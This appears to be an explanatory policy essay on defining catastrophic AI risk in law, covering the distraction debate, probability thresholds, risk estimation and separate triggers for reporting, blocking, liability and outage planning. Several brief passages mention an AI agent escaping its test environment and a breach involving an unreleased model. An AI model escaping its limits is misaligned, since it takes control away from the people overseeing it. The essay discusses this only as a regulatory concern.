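Critics of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement complained that talk of extinction distracted from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They preregistered the experiments by publishing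 their predictions and methods before collecting the data, so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

Hoes and Gilardi had participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then measured how worried the participants were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

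The result is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, so that more concern about extinction leaves less for bias. But the experiments measured the concerns people reported after reading a few headlines online, not which bills a committee debated or which research a foundation funded. Legislatures and newspapers with one reporter covering AI are short of time, unlike the participants, so concern about extinction could still distract institutions from bias even if it doesn't distract the public.

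*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) treats the complaint as a philosophical argument and sets out its premises so that readers can examine each one. The argument needs at least two premises, that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harm and that this reduction is a mistake. Even if the first is true, the second depends on how serious the existential risk is, because a serious enough danger would justify the shift in attention. The complaint therefore can't show that existential risk is small, which has to be established independently.

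In California, attention to catastrophic risk evidently did not crowd out everything else. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, in late September 2025. Two weeks later, he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. One state in one year proves little, though, and nobody knows what California would have passed if it had ignored catastrophic risk.

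A law can cause neglect more directly if it defines catastrophe narrowly and also overrides a wide range of state laws. Harms outside the definition may then have no regulator, however much the public worries about them.

### How likely is too likely?

A definition that gives only a number of deaths leaves open how probable those deaths must be. Safety regulators in other industries have often set limits on severity and probability together. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. California's law uses almost the same number of deaths but sets no probability.

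Regulators can extend such a limit to larger disasters by drawing a line on a graph of frequency against deaths. If the line keeps expected deaths constant, the limit for an accident that kills a million people is 20,000 times lower than for one that kills 50, at one in 100 million per year. Some regulators make the line steeper because they consider one disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. How steep to make it is a value judgement.

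The same reasoning applies to blocking a model. Suppose a temporary suspension would cost the developer and its users $5 billion and would certainly prevent an attack. The suspension breaks even when the probability of the attack equals $5 billion divided by the value of the lives at risk, using the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per life.

| Deaths in the attack | Value of the lives | Probability at which suspension breaks even |
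|---|---|---|
| 50 | $685 million | None, because the suspension costs more than the harm |
| 1,000 | $13.7 billion | 36% |
| 100,000 | $1.37 trillion | 0.36% |
| 1 million | $13.7 trillion | 0.036% |

The $5 billion figure is invented, and few people would judge mass murder entirely by its cost, but the table shows why a fixed requirement of imminence works badly for harms of different sizes. A judge might reasonably ask for strong evidence that an attack is coming before halting a model to save 50 people. If a million people could die, a one-in-2,000 chance of an attack would justify the cost, but hardly anyone would call that imminent.

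Regulators would then need a way to tell a risk of one in 2,000 from a risk of one in 200,000. They can count aircraft engine failures over millions of flights, but they have almost no AI catastrophes to count. If there have been no catastrophes in four years, an analyst who assumed a constant yearly risk could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it was below about 53 per cent, because a risk of that size would produce four years without a catastrophe about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence, from experience alone, that the yearly risk was below one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 years without a catastrophe. The models also change every few months, so even the short record may not apply to the next model.

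In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the risk of human extinction by AI. Past cases can't provide an estimate because nothing in history is similar enough. Astronomers can use a well-tested theory to calculate the orbits of asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

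Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They are right that the figures are too weak to justify drastic measures by themselves. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to allow the model, and in doing so it implicitly judges whether the risk is tolerable. Estimates are also more reliable for parts of a pathway than for the whole. Researchers can test how much a model improves a novice's chances of completing one laboratory step, even if nobody knows how many novices want to start a pandemic.

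*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a compromise along these lines. Companies would first state a limit on risk, such as how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given amount of criminal damage. They would use that limit to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and then base everyday decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. Koessler and co-authors think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limit. Cremer and Kemp would go further and give the public a say, since it bears the risk.

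The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal AI law and warned that the blueprint's evaluations of severe risk relied on methods that do not yet exist. If so, legislators should be wary of writing particular tests into a statute. They could let an agency update the tests, as the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim points out, however, that Anthropic's draft never allows Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Under that draft, evaluators could vouch for their own qualifications, and the companies they examined could pay them. Evaluators hired by the developer would then make much of the decision about what probability of harm is too high.

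### A separate definition for each legal task

Cimino defends the California figures on the grounds that they limit only one power. This reasoning suggests that legislators shouldn't look for a single definition of catastrophic risk, and could instead choose a different test for each thing they want the law to do.

| Legal task | What should trigger it | Minimum harm | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
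| Incident reporting | An AI system escapes its limits, or a safeguard fails | None | The developer, within days |
| Blocking a release | Severity and probability together exceed a published limit | Large, but a lower probability is enough for a larger harm | A regulator, with quick review by a judge |
| Liability | Somebody suffers a loss for which a developer or user is responsible | None | A court, after the harm |
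| Planning for outages | A failure would stop an essential service for longer than people can manage | Set in people affected and days without service | Emergency planners and the regulator of each industry |

Reporting needs the lowest threshold, because it is meant to help people learn from events that did little damage. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, which looks for patterns before anyone dies. A threshold of 50 deaths would exclude such events, and a poorly chosen exemption can exclude them too. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might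 not have covered it. A low threshold also has a drawback, since officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one.

The bar for blocking a release should be high because a mistaken order can ruin a company and cut off its customers. A short provisional order, followed by a hearing within days, would partly meet Mowshowitz's demand for speed and partly ease Cimino's fear of abuse. But a company can lose customers in a week, and some models could do irreversible harm sooner.

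Liability law doesn't need a definition of catastrophe in most cases. If a model's mistake kills one patient, the family should be able to seek compensation without showing that 50 other people died. Anthropic (2026) itself proposed in its June framework that compliance with federal rules should not give developers immunity or a "safe harbor" under state liability law. A threshold becomes useful when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, as it might after a pandemic. For a similar problem, American nuclear law requires reactor operators to contribute to a shared compensation fund. It also lets victims of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" win compensation without proving fault. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify. Legislators who set a threshold for extraordinary AI accidents could easily write generous rules that,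 like these, don't apply even to the industry's best-known accident.

Outage planning should ignore the cause, because an electricity company needs the same trained engineers whether its AI fails because of a hacker, a faulty update or a foreign government's order. Planners need to know how many people would lose the service, for how long, and whether they could manage without it. A definition for this purpose can leave out biological weapons and include many ordinary software faults.

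Using several definitions would require companies to keep track of them all, and lawyers would look for gaps between them. A single number is also easier for politicians to agree on, which may be why California's figures spread to New York and Illinois in less than a year. Legislators could avoid some of the confusion by using the same scale of harm throughout and varying only the level at which each duty begins. The UK's risk register and the OECD's categories, which range from incident to disaster, both provide such a scale.

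The approach gives each of the three drivers at least one suitable legal tool. An agent that escapes its test environment should first be reported, then blocked if its successors could do much worse. Planning rules could require hospitals that share a model to keep a tested backup. If officials wrongly accuse people based on a model's output, as the Post Office did with Horizon, liability law can make them pay, but only if the victims can obtain evidence that the system was wrong. A right to see Horizon's records might have helped the sub-postmasters more than any definition of catastrophe would have.
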